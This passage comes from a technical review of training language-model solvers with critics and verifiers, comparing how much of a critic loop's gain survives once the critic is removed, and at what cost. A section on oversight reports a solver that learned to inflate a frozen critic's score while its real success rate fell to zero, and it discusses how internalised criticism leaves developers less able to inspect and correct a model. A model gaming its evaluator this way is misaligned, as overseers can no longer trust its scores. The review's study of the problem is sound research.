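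A developer may care more about whether the new solver can replace the current system than about what it could do with a verifier. The next table therefore includes the reward-trained solver's score after twenty rounds, along with two other ways of training the solver. All scores combine both groups.

| Training after ordinary reward training | First attempt | After up to 20 rounds | Added by the loop |
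|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 | 6.7 |
| Part of a reference solution in the prompt | 29.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 |
| ViL with self-verification | 29.8 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| ViL with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 | 12.1 |

The ViL solver scores 31.2% on its first attempt, slightly above the older solver's 30.4% after twenty rounds. By this measure, training has internalised the whole benefit of the old loop, with a retained share of 112%.

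The old loop was weak, however. Wu and Raghunathan list the 30.4% among results that used no reference solutions, so the loop didn't use the STV verifier, and the solver was almost certainly checking its own work. They report that the trained verifier lifted this solver's results well above its self-verification score, so a developer who already had that verifier might lose accuracy by switching to the new solver's first attempts. They don't give the older solver's score with the trained verifier, but they say ViL improved the loop's final accuracy by 33%. If that figure compares the two solvers with the same trained verifier on these problems, the older solver reached about 32.6%, a little above the new solver's first attempt.

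The older solver was also poor at using criticism. In a separate test, the researchers compared revising an answer r times with sampling r + 1 independent answers and letting the verifier choose one. Revision worked better for the untrained solver and the ViL solver, but not for the reward-trained solver, which had trained only on first attempts and had never learned to use feedback. Twenty rounds of revision were therefore not the best use of its computing time.

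The ViL solver makes better first attempts than the reward-trained solver, and it also gains more from the loop. Twenty rounds corrected about 9% of the problems the reward-trained solver had failed at first (6.7 of 76.3 points), compared with about 18% for the ViL solver with the trained verifier (12.1 of 68.8). Some of that difference comes from the better verifier, but the solver that trained with self-verification also reached 14%. Training in the loop evidently improves the solver's use of criticism as well as its first attempts.

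Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an independent experiment, *MulFeRL*. They trained solvers with feedback from GPT-4o, then tested them on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, with and without further feedback. The solver trained with their method scored higher on the first attempt than the other solvers did. More rounds of feedback still improved its score, though the gains tended to level off in later rounds.

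The number of rounds before accuracy levels off seems to vary. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), a trained critic raised a small solver's accuracy on MATH500 from 62.4% to 70.2% on the second attempt and 71.6% on the third, and accuracy then stayed roughly flat. That critic had trained only on two-turn exchanges. MATH500 is also much easier than the problems in the ViL experiment, where harder problems tended to benefit from more rounds than easier ones.

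### Why first attempts improved

ViL never rewards a first attempt as such, but it puts some pressure on first attempts all the same. Let p be the chance that the first attempt is right, and q the chance that the loop corrects it if it is wrong. If the verifier always accepts right answers, the chance of a reward is

p + (1 − p) q

Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability p, and the loop corrects a failed first attempt with probability q. Raising p by one point then raises the final success rate by 1 − q points. With q at 18%, a better first attempt keeps about 82% of the value it would have in ordinary training. If the loop corrected nearly every mistake, training would put almost no pressure on the model to get its first attempt right.

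*Progress-SQL* (2026) trains a model to write database queries over several turns, with a reward that shrinks with each additional turn. When the researchers removed this discount, so that late corrections no longer earned less, the model came to rely on long series of corrections, and its single-turn results fell sharply. Feedback may make a faulty query fairly easy to repair, whereas most of the very hard mathematics problems stayed unsolved even after twenty rounds.

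A small q can explain why ViL didn't harm first attempts, but not why it improved them. Ordinary reward training puts full pressure on the first attempt, and it had stopped producing improvements. Running it longer, with as much extra computation as ViL used, closed none of the gap. ViL must therefore provide something that more ordinary reward training can't.

The most likely candidate is success on problems that the solver otherwise always fails, which give GRPO no signal. Such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a DAPO collection of problems, and it failed all 32 attempts on more than half of them. A verifier's comment can turn one of those failures into a success, which gives GRPO a difference in reward to learn from.

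This doesn't explain why succeeding with help would improve attempts made without it. Qu and colleagues studied this question with a different kind of help, the opening lines of a human-written solution. They trained their solver on equal numbers of problems with and without these lines. They suggest that help brings the solver to a point from which it can learn to finish. Afterwards, an unaided attempt only has to reach a similar point, because the solver can already continue from there.

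They tested this account by changing one instruction, so that the solver had to continue from the opening without repeating or rephrasing any of it. The solver then did better on problems with help and worse on problems without it. Repeating the borrowed steps had apparently given it practice in situations close to those it would meet alone. A solver that revises its answer in ViL also tends to work through much of the problem again, so the same mechanism may operate there, although the experiment involved openings and not criticism.

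In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the solver only on problems that came with the opening of a correct solution, yet its success on the same problems without that opening rose substantially. The solver sometimes learned a different strategy from the one in the opening, which suggests that it did more than memorise the text. They attribute the improvement to the solver using the same weights with and without help.

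The second row of the previous table shows the effect of this kind of help on the same solver that ViL used. Giving the solver part of a reference solution during training raised its first-attempt score to 29.1%, only 2.1 points below ViL with the trained verifier. Any help that produces successes on hard problems might therefore provide most of the improvement in first attempts, whether or not it involves criticism.

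This might also explain part of the disagreement with RLTF, where first attempts were mostly no better after plain two-turn training than after one-turn training. RLTF's solver started untrained, so it could still improve a lot with ordinary reward. ViL's solver had already stopped improving with ordinary reward, and the problems it still failed were the ones where help mattered. The two experiments also differ in their tasks, critics and number of rounds, and no run has changed only the starting point.

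### When the solver trains on its own checks

The variant with self-verification is the stronger evidence that first-attempt accuracy depends little on the verifier. It uses no reference solution at any stage, but its first attempts reached 29.8%, achieving 81% of the gain from ViL with the trained verifier. The difference of 1.4 points, on about 300 problems, is too small to be sure of. After twenty rounds the gap was 3.9 points, with 43.3% for the trained verifier and 39.4% for self-verification. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that the loop produces most of the training benefit, while the better verifier helps mainly at inference.

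It is less clear why the loop helps. The solver might benefit from the content of its own criticism, or just from a chance to revise. Training another solver to revise without feedback, as Meng and colleagues did for web pages, would help to distinguish these explanations, but none of the four rows provides that comparison.

Other experiments also find that a model's own criticism helps considerably in training, though less than a stronger critic's. *MulFeRL* uses feedback only when all eight of a solver's attempts at a problem fail. With Qwen3-4B, the average over eight mathematics and science benchmarks was 61.2% after GRPO and 68.4% with feedback from GPT-4o. When a frozen copy of the untrained solver wrote the feedback, the average was 65.6%, about 62% of the gain from GPT-4o's feedback. With a weaker critic of 1.7 billion parameters, the average was 61.3%, practically the same as GRPO.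 The critic therefore has to meet some minimum standard, though a model of the solver's own size can meet it.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compares two critics on logic puzzles with more people than those in training. The baseline, a form of self-distillation, scored 56.7%. Adding critiques from GPT-5-mini raised this to 60.6%, and adding the solver's own critiques instead raised it to 59.3%, a gain two thirds as large. But both critics could see a verified solution during training, so this result is weaker evidence about unaided self-criticism than the ViL variant provides.

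### Limits of the experiment

Both stages depend on known answers. STV needs a worked solution for every training problem. The self-verification variant does not, but its reward still requires the correct final answer. Neither would transfer directly to essays or designs, which may have no single answer to compare with.

All the solver results come from one 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The science experiment trained only a verifier, so it did not test first attempts after ViL. The researchers varied the verifier's size, and a 4-billion-parameter verifier became competitive with the 8-billion one, but they leave larger solvers to future work.

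The 24% retained share comes from a four-point gain over about 150 problems, so solving a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. The untrained solver also failed nearly all of these problems, which left the verifier plenty to correct. On ordinary problems, where first attempts are more often right, the loop could add less, and the retained share could be quite different.

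## What is lost when the critic is removed

How much performance a solver keeps without its critic depends partly on what the critic contributed. The table gives the main figures for the share kept, measured against both baselines where the published scores allow it.

| Method and test | Share over untrained solver | Share over reward-trained solver | What the critic had that the solver lacked | Does the solver still revise its work? |
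|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLook, Qwen, 300 web tasks | 61% | 18% | Screenshots, about ten times the parameters | Yes, up to three times |
| Learning the Loop, 9B, WebRise | 79% | 48% | Nothing (same model) | No |
| RLTF, Feedback Modeling, Knights and Knaves | 96% | 94% | About thirty times the parameters | No |
| RLTF, Feedback Modeling, MATH500 (DeepMath) | 62% | 33% | About thirty times the parameters | No |
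| SDPO, LiveCodeBench | about 140% | not available | Test output and, if one existed, a correct solution | No |
| ICRL, ALFWorld, own critic | 92% | 64% | The result of the failed attempt | No |
| ViL, hardest mathematics | 54% | 24% | Nothing at inference, worked solutions in training | No |
| ViL, both groups | not available | 38% | Nothing at inference, worked solutions in training | No |

DeepSeekMath-V2 is missing because there is no score for its solver without the training. SDPO's share can exceed 100% because its critic-loop score comes from an untrained model.

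The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these shares. But a critic can be hard to replace even without extra evidence. ViL's verifier had about as many parameters as the solver and no extra evidence at inference, yet removing the verifier eliminated three quarters of the gain over reward training on the hardest problems.

### The limit on imitating a better-informed critic

ReLook and Feedback Modeling train the solver to predict the critic's comments. If the critic has evidence that the solver lacks, there is a limit to how well the solver can do this. Call the evidence S, and let x be everything that both models have, such as the request and the page's code. The critic writes comment c with probability p(c | x, S), and the student predicts it with probability q(c | x). With the critic first in the divergence, as in ReLook, the average loss is

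L(q) = E[ KL( p(c | x, S) ‖ q(c | x) ) ]

Now let p̄(c | x) be the critic's distribution averaged over all the evidence that could accompany x. Since log(p/q) = log(p/p̄) + log(p̄/q), and the second logarithm doesn't depend on S, the loss splits in two:

L(q) = E[ KL( p(c | x, S) ‖ p̄(c | x) ) ] + E[ KL( p̄(c | x) ‖ q(c | x) ) ]

Training on the same inputs can change only the second term, which reaches zero when q equals p̄. The best student therefore reproduces the critic's average distribution over comments. The first term is the conditional mutual information I(c; S | x), which measures how much information the evidence adds about the comment once x is known.

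Suppose the critic looks at many sign-up pages whose code seems much alike to the student. It reports overlapping elements in 30% of cases and bad colours in the other 70%, and it is always right. A student that has learned these frequencies perfectly, and picks its comments accordingly, names the right fault with probability

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

The remaining loss is 0.61 in natural-log units. If the student always named the colours as the problem, it would be right more often, 70% of the time, but would never report an overlap. In either case, its comments could read just like the critic's.

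The average is the best match only when the critic comes first in the divergence. When the student comes first, as in SDPO's main loss, the best match is a normalised geometric mean, which gives low probability to anything that some of the evidence makes very unlikely. If the critic in the example gave its answer 99% probability each time instead of 100%, this student would mention overlap in only 14% of cases.

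This limit applies to comments, so it restricts the self-critique loop more than the first attempt. A solver doesn't need to know which fault a page has if it has learned to avoid both. It can keep buttons in the normal flow of the page and choose readable colours every time. A first attempt has a similar limit only when the right answer depends on S, as when a user wants a page in their company's colours but hasn't named them.

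### Missing information and missing computation

If x determines S, the mutual information is zero, and in principle a student could match the critic exactly. ReLook's screenshots are close to this case. Li and colleagues rendered pages in a browser with fixed local copies of fonts and images and fixed seeds for timers, so the code determined what the page looked like. But the solver, a 7-billion-parameter text model, may be unable to work out the layout from the code without rendering it. If it cannot tell two pages apart, the 58% calculation still applies in practice.

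Live search results and a user's private data are different because a model can't derive them from its weights, however large it is or long it trains. For example, it can learn when train delays are likely, which is the averaging described above, but it can't derive today's delays.

More training or a larger model may supply a missing computation, but a model that lacks information needs access to it. An easier way to supply the computation is to keep the tool and drop only the critic. Song and colleagues point out that a model can often still run code once it is in use. A web-coding solver that accepts images could also keep the browser and inspect its own screenshots.

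The same evidence can belong to both categories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed browser may not reflect the variety of real devices. A screenshot from one user's phone contains information about that phone that isn't in the code.

### Can training supply the computation?

Tsilivis and colleagues studied this with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. One task used a counter that adds a series of numbers and wraps around at n, like a clock. The network had to give the counter's final position after 15, 20 or 25 steps.

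Tsilivis and colleagues found that networks trained to write down every intermediate position succeeded, including on inputs drawn from a different distribution, while networks trained only on the final answer failed. They then continued training the successful networks while gradually removing the written positions. Many learned to give the final answer at once, which training on the answer alone had not achieved. Even a one-layer network could do this, so a network doesn't need a separate layer for each step it used to write.

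They also proved a version of this result for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd. Learning parity directly from examples is believed to be computationally hard. Their simplified one-layer transformer first learns it with the running result written out after each relevant bit. As training removes these results one by one, the network learns to compute the answer directly, and the final version is correct on every input. The whole process takes polynomial time, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

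A critic loop is also a slow procedure that produces intermediate text, so criticism in training might similarly make a hard task learnable. ViL fits this idea, since its solver had stopped improving under ordinary reward and improved again inside the loop. But the analogy is loose, because the counter's intermediate positions are always correct and lead directly to the answer, while a critique may be wrong or irrelevant.

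The drawback was lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, in this case ones whose numbers had an unusual total. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the networks found shortcuts that work for typical inputs. The parity proof avoids this problem, probably because it fixes part of the network in advance.

Some computations were harder to internalise than others of about the same size. Counters that wrap at 11 or 13 failed more often than those that wrap at 14, 15 or 16. A likely reason is that a counter that wraps at 15 can be split into counters that wrap at 3 and 5, which the network can run in parallel, while a counter that wraps at a prime number can't be split this way. If critics' judgments vary in the same way, some kinds of criticism may be much harder to train into a solver than others that look equally simple.

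Training on feedback can also damage abilities outside the task, as with SDPO's suppressed doubt and ReLook's lower score on general programming. However, Hübotter and colleagues report that on-policy self-distillation avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. As another precaution, *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) trains the solver with ordinary reward on correct answers and has it imitate the feedback-informed teacher only on wrong ones.

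### Missing skill

A critic can also help because it is better at the task than the solver. This is the most likely reason for RLTF's low shares in mathematics, where the critic was far larger than the solver and sometimes revealed the answer.

A critic's skill comes partly from training in criticism as well as from size. Wu and Raghunathan paired an 8-billion-parameter solver with verifiers of 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, which did no better before training than the solver checking its own work. After training, the loop solved 26.4% of the problems with the larger of these verifiers and 21.7% with the smaller, compared with 20.6% when the untrained 8-billion-parameter model did the checking. With a trained verifier of the solver's own size, it solved 27.4%. A solver four times as large solved 17.8% on its first attempts, but it didn't get the twenty rounds that the smaller solver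 had.

A solver doesn't automatically learn to check its own work as it gets better at solving. When Wu and Raghunathan trained their solver on reward until it stopped improving, its self-checking improved only marginally.

Training in the other direction, from critic to solver, may work better. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 pairs of answers to train a vision-language model to pick the better answer in each pair. The model also became better at answering questions itself. The researchers had removed the original judge's criteria from the training data, so the model had to find its own reasons for preferring an answer. Together with the earlier results on self-verification, this suggests that a solver can learn much of the skill of a critic of similar size. A critic's skill is therefore probably easier to recover than its information, if the solver is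 large enough.

### Missing independence

Even a critic with no more evidence or skill than the solver can help if it makes different mistakes. The share of tasks that end in a wrong answer the critic has accepted is

P(solver wrong) × P(critic accepts | solver wrong)

Suppose the solver is wrong on 20% of tasks and an independent critic accepts one wrong answer in ten. Then 2% of tasks end with an accepted mistake. If the critic instead shares the misconception behind half of the solver's errors, it might accept all of those and one in ten of the rest, which raises the figure to 11%. A critic with the same weights as the solver is more likely to share its misconceptions.

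In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. Performance collapsed when the model criticised its own answers and rose substantially with a sound external checker, a program that never accepts a wrong answer. Most of the gain remained when the model was simply asked to try again after each rejection.

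That experiment used only prompting and a model that is now old. Trained models can do much better, as DeepSeekMath-V2's self-checking search shows. Besides being independent of GPT-4, the checker reliably carried out a computation that GPT-4 did badly. Verdicts alone were nearly enough on those puzzles, but Wu and Raghunathan found that written feedback added several points even when the verdicts were perfect.

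*Beyond Introspection* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the critic's independence. Its critic is a classifier with 783 million parameters, about a tenth the size of Llama 3 8B, one of the solvers. The classifier gets the question, the earlier attempts and the latest answer with its reasoning, and can only accept or reject that answer. After a rejection the solver tries again, and if the classifier rejects every attempt, the system gives no answer. The classifier learned from the solver's right and wrong attempts, with a greater penalty for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one.

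| Solver and method | Accuracy over four question sets |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, alone | 72.5% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned on the same amount of data | 79.8% |
| Llama 3, with the outside classifier | 81.8% |
| GPT-4, alone | 86.1% |
| GPT-4, criticising itself | 83.4% |
| GPT-4, with the outside classifier | 87.9% |

Self-criticism made GPT-4 perform worse, while a far smaller external classifier made it perform slightly better. But the comparison favours the classifier, because it had trained on correct answers from these question sets and GPT-4's self-critic had not.

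The Llama results are fairer in this respect. Fine-tuning the solver gave 78% of the classifier's gain, with no critic at inference. This isn't quite the share of the gain that remains when the critic is removed, since the solver was trained on answers rather than criticism, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from the training data rather than from having a separate critic. The classifier's remaining two-point lead may not come from the critic's independence either. The solver used with the classifier wrote out its reasoning and had several tries, while the fine-tuned solver had one try and didn't write out its reasoning. Most of the classifier's advantage also came from one question set, CommonsenseQA, where it led by 5.1 points, compared with 0.6 on two others.

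Adding more critics doesn't guarantee independence. Tayal and colleagues report in their survey that debates among models with the same biases tend to end in redundant agreement, and that debate doesn't consistently beat simpler single-model methods. However, a single model can be made somewhat less dependent on its earlier answers. *CURE* (2026) trains one model to solve problems, criticise its answers and write hints for another attempt, but leaves the wrong answer out of the next prompt so that the model doesn't stay anchored to it. ICRL does the same. This removes the influence of the old text, but a misconception in the weights can still affect the new attempt.

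### The case for self-criticism

A separate critic can have less information than the solver. The solver's prompt may include a long conversation with the user, tool results and its own earlier reasoning, while the critic gets only the finished answer. The averaging argument then applies in reverse, because the critic has to guess at context that the solver has. For example, ROFT's agent learned slightly more from its own explanations than from those of a frozen copy of the untrained agent. But a developer can give an outside critic the full record, so this problem often comes from the set-up rather than from the use of an outside critic.

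Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results for self-criticism in *Refining Over Resampling*. They had a model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, criticise and correct each one over four rounds, and choose the final answer by vote. They compared this with having a separate 32-billion-parameter model pick the best of eight uncorrected solutions. Across four solvers and five benchmarks, self-correction won 14 of the 20 comparisons, tied three and lost three.

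But self-correction used far more computing time. Each round takes three calls per solution, so self-correction makes 104 calls to the solver per problem, compared with eight, plus the scoring, when the outside model picks the answer. The outside model also only chose among finished answers and gave no feedback for revising them.

Most of the gain came from repeated rewriting rather than criticism. On MATH500, the smallest solver scored 29.4% with a vote over eight plain solutions, 55.6% with repeated rewriting but no critiques, and 58.0% with critiques added. On every benchmark where Bilal and colleagues tested them, the critiques either made no difference or raised scores, usually by one to five points. Self-criticism without special training therefore no longer has to make answers worse, as it did in the 2023 experiments, but it added little here.

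External critics also make mistakes, and their reward affects which ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, first trained critics with rewards based only on the solver's revised answer. When the reward depended on whether the revision was correct, or on how much it improved, the critic became too cautious, protecting right answers but correcting few wrong ones. When the reward favoured corrections, the critic became too aggressive and pushed the solver to change right answers as well. In each case the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

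One approach has been to train the critic to judge answers first and then to give advice, while still rewarding accurate verdicts. ICRL doesn't need this because the environment determines which attempts have failed. Without such an environment, a critic that gives good advice on wrong answers can still do harm by giving advice on right ones.

The solver can also learn to resist bad criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It gives a penalty of 1 for abandoning a right answer but only 0.1 for staying wrong, because a larger penalty for staying wrong might teach the solver to change its answers blindly.

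Tayal and colleagues note that a model with correct tool output may still misidentify the cause of an error. For example, a critic with a screenshot can correctly identify that a button is in the wrong place but attribute the error to the wrong line of code.

### What removing the critic means for oversight

Developers can log a separate critic's comments, compare them with human judgments, and replace the critic without retraining the solver. In ArtifactsBench, web developers assessed 200 tasks, and the model later used as ReLook's critic agreed with them more than 90% of the time. ReLook could rely on that result because its critic was a separate model.

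When the solver writes its own criticism, developers can still read it, but the critic is no longer independent of the solver. If training has improved only the first attempt, there is no criticism to read. Developers can test the solver's answers, but they can't tell which faults it checked for, and they can't correct one of its standards without retraining it.

A solver trained against a critic may also learn to raise the critic's score instead of doing the task well. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. At iteration 250 of training against a frozen critic, the solver succeeded on 78% of its training batch. By iteration 1,500, the critic's score had risen from about 3 to over 80, and the success rate had fallen to zero. Better frozen critics didn't prevent this, but updating the critic on the solver's latest attempts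 after every step did.

In that experiment, the training signal passed directly through the critic's internal calculations, which makes the critic's weaknesses unusually easy to exploit. The methods in the table use a critic's scores or written comments, so a collapse should be slower and less likely. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic supplied the only reward, and no experiments checked its judgments during training. The solver still generally improved on the two machine-learning tasks tested. The researchers chose 16 judgments per reward as a compromise between reliability and cost. Training was short, at 40 steps in the main setting, so the result doesn't rule out exploitation later on.

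The danger also depends on how training uses the critic's output. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) changed some negative critiques to positive ones. An agent that received the critiques as rewards pursued the false praise much more than one whose training used them only to reweight other rewards. By the same reasoning, ViL and ICRL should be safer than ReLook, because known answers or the environment determine whether their solvers succeed, while ReLook's critic directly sets the reward.

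Developers who remove a critic after training have reason to keep a second one that the solver never trained against, like the separate judge in ReLook's evaluation. The second critic won't reveal mistakes it shares with the first, so people would still need to check some of the solver's answers.

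## What each arrangement costs

A developer who drops the critic gives up some quality and some oversight but pays less for every later query. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how many queries the solver will answer before the developer has to retrain it.

### The break-even point

Suppose an arrangement costs F to train, c to answer one query, and R to update when the task, the standard or the underlying model changes. After N queries and m updates, the total cost is

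C = F + cN + mR

Comparing a solver with a critic ("loop") and a solver trained to work without one ("alone"), the totals are equal at

N* = [ (F_alone − F_loop) + m (R_alone − R_loop) ] ÷ (c_loop − c_alone)

Beyond N* queries, the solver without a critic is cheaper. If the critic is an existing model with a prompt, F_loop is close to zero, and so is R_loop, because an update only means editing the prompt. If every update of the trained solver means repeating the whole training run, the formula becomes

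N* = (1 + m) F_alone ÷ (c_loop − c_alone)

On average, the savings then have to cover a full training run in each period between updates.

The formula assumes that both arrangements give equally good answers. If the critic's better answers are worth an extra v per query, the saving per query shrinks to c_loop − c_alone − v. When v is larger than the difference in cost, dropping the critic is not worthwhile at any number of queries.

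### ReLook's training bill

Li and colleagues give enough detail to try this on ReLook. They trained for at most 40 steps of 80 minutes on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the solver and half the critic:

64 × (80 ÷ 60) × 40 ≈ 3,413 GPU-hours

They then timed 100 queries with the solver on four GPUs and the critic on eight. A query took 123.04 seconds on average with the critic and 18.03 seconds without it. Counting every GPU as occupied for the whole query, that is 12 × 123.04 = 1,476 GPU-seconds (0.410 GPU-hours) against 4 × 18.03 = 72 GPU-seconds (0.020 GPU-hours). So

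N* = 3,413 ÷ 0.390 ≈ 8,750 queries

A service that writes 300 pages a day would get there in about a month.

This break-even number is probably much too low for a busy service, though. Li and colleagues ran one query at a time, so the critic's GPUs sat idle while the solver ran, and vice versa. Training used the GPUs far more efficiently. If its batch size of 256 counts requests, each with eight trajectories, the full run produced 81,920 trajectories at about 150 GPU-seconds each. That includes the critic's comments, the discarded revisions and the weight updates, but it is only a tenth of the GPU time used by one timed query. A service that ran the loop as efficiently as the training program did would save at most 150 GPU-seconds per query by dropping the critic, so it would need at least 81,920 queries to break even.

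The same reasoning gives a general lower bound on N*. If training runs the loop M times, at the same cost per run as in use, then F_alone is at least M × c_loop. Each later query saves less than c_loop, so the solver has to answer more than M queries before the savings cover the cost of training (N* > M).

The estimate covers only one training run, but Li and colleagues tried five values of β, and a full run for each would multiply the cost by five. They also don't name the GPUs they trained on, so an hour of training may not cost the same as an hour of use.

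A bigger problem is that the timing compares the same trained solver with and without its critic. Both versions need the training, so a developer who already has this solver saves money from the first query by dropping the critic. Dropping it saves 0.39 GPU-hours per page but lowers the score on the Lite benchmark by 2.44 points. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, keeping the critic costs about 32 cents per point per page, or less with efficient batching. I would call that cheap for a company's home page but expensive for a throwaway prototype.

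The break-even formula is meant for a different choice, between training a solver and giving an untrained one a critic. Nobody timed the untrained solver with the critic. A sensible developer would stop the solver before its revisions began to make the pages worse, which would shorten the loop and raise the break-even point further.

Users also have to wait, and adding GPUs doesn't shorten the wait much, because the solver can't start revising until the critic has finished. Two minutes is a long time to wait for a draft. The ReLook paper says the delay without the critic is comparable to the base model's, but it doesn't report how long the base model takes to produce a single answer. The 18 seconds include up to three rounds of self-editing, so a solver with good enough first attempts could be faster.

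### Training the search tool instead of the solver

*Critic-R* (Alam, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) compares a critic loop with a search tool trained on the loop's output. The solver is a 14-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, it comments on what it found. A 72-billion-parameter critic reads the comment and the retrieved passage, and rewrites the search if it judges the passage inadequate. Each search can be refined at most twice.

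The loop sorts passages into accepted and rejected ones, which can serve as training data for the retriever, the 400-million-parameter model that picks passages. Its loss is

L = −log [ exp(sim(q, z⁺) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_z exp(sim(q, z) ÷ τ) ]

Here q is the query and z⁺ is an accepted passage, both represented as vectors (lists of numbers), and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The sum runs over the accepted passage, passages the critic rejected for the same search, and passages from other searches in the batch. The constant τ, set to 0.02, controls how sharply the loss separates these passages. Training moves the query's vector towards that of the accepted passage and away from those of the others.

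The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. In the last row, the agent gets three passages per search instead of one and uses neither the critic nor the trained retriever.

| System | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 41.5 | 43.7 | 18.5 | 35.2 | 34.7 |
| Trained retriever | 42.9 | 45.0 | 19.1 | 44.8 | 37.9 |
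| Original retriever with critic | 44.3 | 45.8 | 21.3 | 44.8 | 39.0 |
| Trained retriever with critic | 43.7 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| Original retriever, three passages | 45.4 | 44.8 | 20.9 | 48.8 | 40.0 |

The trained retriever keeps 75% of the critic's gain in average score without using a critic at inference time. But that average gives Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, the same weight as 2Wiki, which has 12,576. The share falls to 43% without Bamboogle, and to 53% if every question counts equally.

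In the last row, the agent reads three passages per search instead of one. This does about as well as having a 72-billion-parameter model check every search, and it only makes the agent's prompt longer. The trained retriever still helps with three passages, but its advantage shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.3. Alam and colleagues give the checking loop's scores only for one passage per search and report no running times, so the methods can't be compared at equal budgets. A developer should probably try the extra passages first.

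The lower bound from the previous section also applies here. The retriever was trained on about 78,000 searches from runs of the loop, all on questions the agent answered correctly. The loop must have handled many more searches on questions it got wrong. Dropping the critic therefore can't save computation overall until the agent has made more than 78,000 further searches, unless the developer was already running the loop for users and could collect the data without extra runs. Even then, someone would have to know which answers were right.

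### A critique loop against reinforcement learning

*AInstein* compares a critique loop with a solver that someone else had trained. Both write research plans for 2,645 problems, each with ten grading criteria from experts. The trained solver is a version of Qwen-3-30B-A3B that had gone through reinforcement learning on thousands of such criteria. The critique loop uses a version with no extra training, which revises its plan after a reviewing model criticizes it using criteria that the reviewer came up with.

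| Field | Trained with reinforcement learning | Untrained, with critique loop |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 31.4% | 33.1% |
| General science | 30.6% | 34.8% |
| Biomedicine | 44.9% | 47.4% |

The figures are the share of grading criteria that the plans met. The loop scored higher in all three fields, but it used more computation, with a median of three model calls per plan on this benchmark compared with one for a solver that just answers. Training would therefore save about two calls per plan. The break-even number of plans is the cost of the training run, which the paper doesn't give, divided by the cost of two calls. A fairer test would also let the trained solver use three calls or run the loop.

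The choice of judge may also favour the loop. GPT-OSS-120B scored the plans and was also the critic in the paper's main experiments. The paper doesn't specify which critic worked with Qwen. If it was GPT-OSS-120B, the loop had help from a model four times the solver's size and revised its plans using feedback from the same model that later graded them.

Some problems also take far more calls than the median. On a second set of problems, taken from conference papers, the loop took a median of five or six calls, but one problem in twenty took about 60 or more. Those few problems alone add at least three calls to the average, so a call budget based on the median would be too small.

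Giving the solver and critic the actual grading criteria produced the largest gain, and it required neither training nor extra rounds. GPT-OSS-120B's plans improved by 23% to 26%, compared with roughly 2% to 4% when the critic made up its own criteria. The invented criteria covered about 70% of the real ones, and those they missed were mostly specific to the problem. Since no developer has an expert's marking scheme for every request, the larger gain is an upper limit on what to expect in practice. Still, a company that knows its own standards can add them to a critic's prompt the same day.

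### When the standard or the solver changes

If a company decides that every button on its pages must be larger, someone can add a line to a separate critic's prompt, but the developer may have to retrain a solver that has learned the old standard. ReLook's low estimate is that it takes 8,750 queries to justify the training. If the standard changes every month, the company would have to generate about 290 pages a day to reach that number, or about 2,700 a day at the higher estimate.

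Reflection trained into a solver is stored in its weights, so it doesn't carry over when the solver is replaced, while an external critic can work with several solvers. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter verifier to check reasoning against supplied passages, then paired it with five solvers of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy across three sets of questions that combine facts from several passages rose from 76.7% to 85.6%.

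The same verifier raised the scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini by about three points, though each was tested on only 300 questions. Both are commercial models with private weights, so outside developers can't freely retrain them with methods like ReLook or ICRL. An external critic may be the only practical option for many AI users.

SAFE's verifier checks every step of the reasoning before the solver writes the next one. With a limit of ten steps and three retries per step, a question can require up to 40 attempts and 40 checks in total. Most questions should need far fewer, and Kwon and colleagues describe the overhead as moderate. They reduce it by reusing stored computation for text the models have already processed.

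Those checks can make up for a smaller solver. A 4-billion-parameter solver with the verifier scored 84.3%, while an older 14-billion-parameter solver without it scored 80.7%. Having the solvers check their own steps added calls and lowered the average to 75.2%.

But the verifier had an advantage because it was trained on 11,500 examples built from the same three question sets. Kwon and colleagues didn't fine-tune a solver on them. In *Beyond Introspection*, fine-tuning the solver gave most of the benefit of the outside classifier, so fine-tuning, which takes fewer resources, may have worked well here too.

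### Making the critic cheaper

A developer who keeps the critic can still reduce its cost by using a smaller one. Wu and Raghunathan's 4-billion-parameter verifier scored within a point of one twice its size. In Critic-R, a 14-billion-parameter critic achieved 77% of the gain from a 72-billion-parameter one, and a 32-billion-parameter critic achieved 96%. With a weaker agent, the 32-billion-parameter critic did better than the largest.

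Shorter feedback also saves money. SAFE's verifier normally explains what is wrong and then advises how to fix it, but most of the explanation could be cut with little loss of accuracy. For the three solvers tested, accuracy averaged 85.6% with the advice alone, 86.0% with both parts, and 81.4% with the explanation alone.

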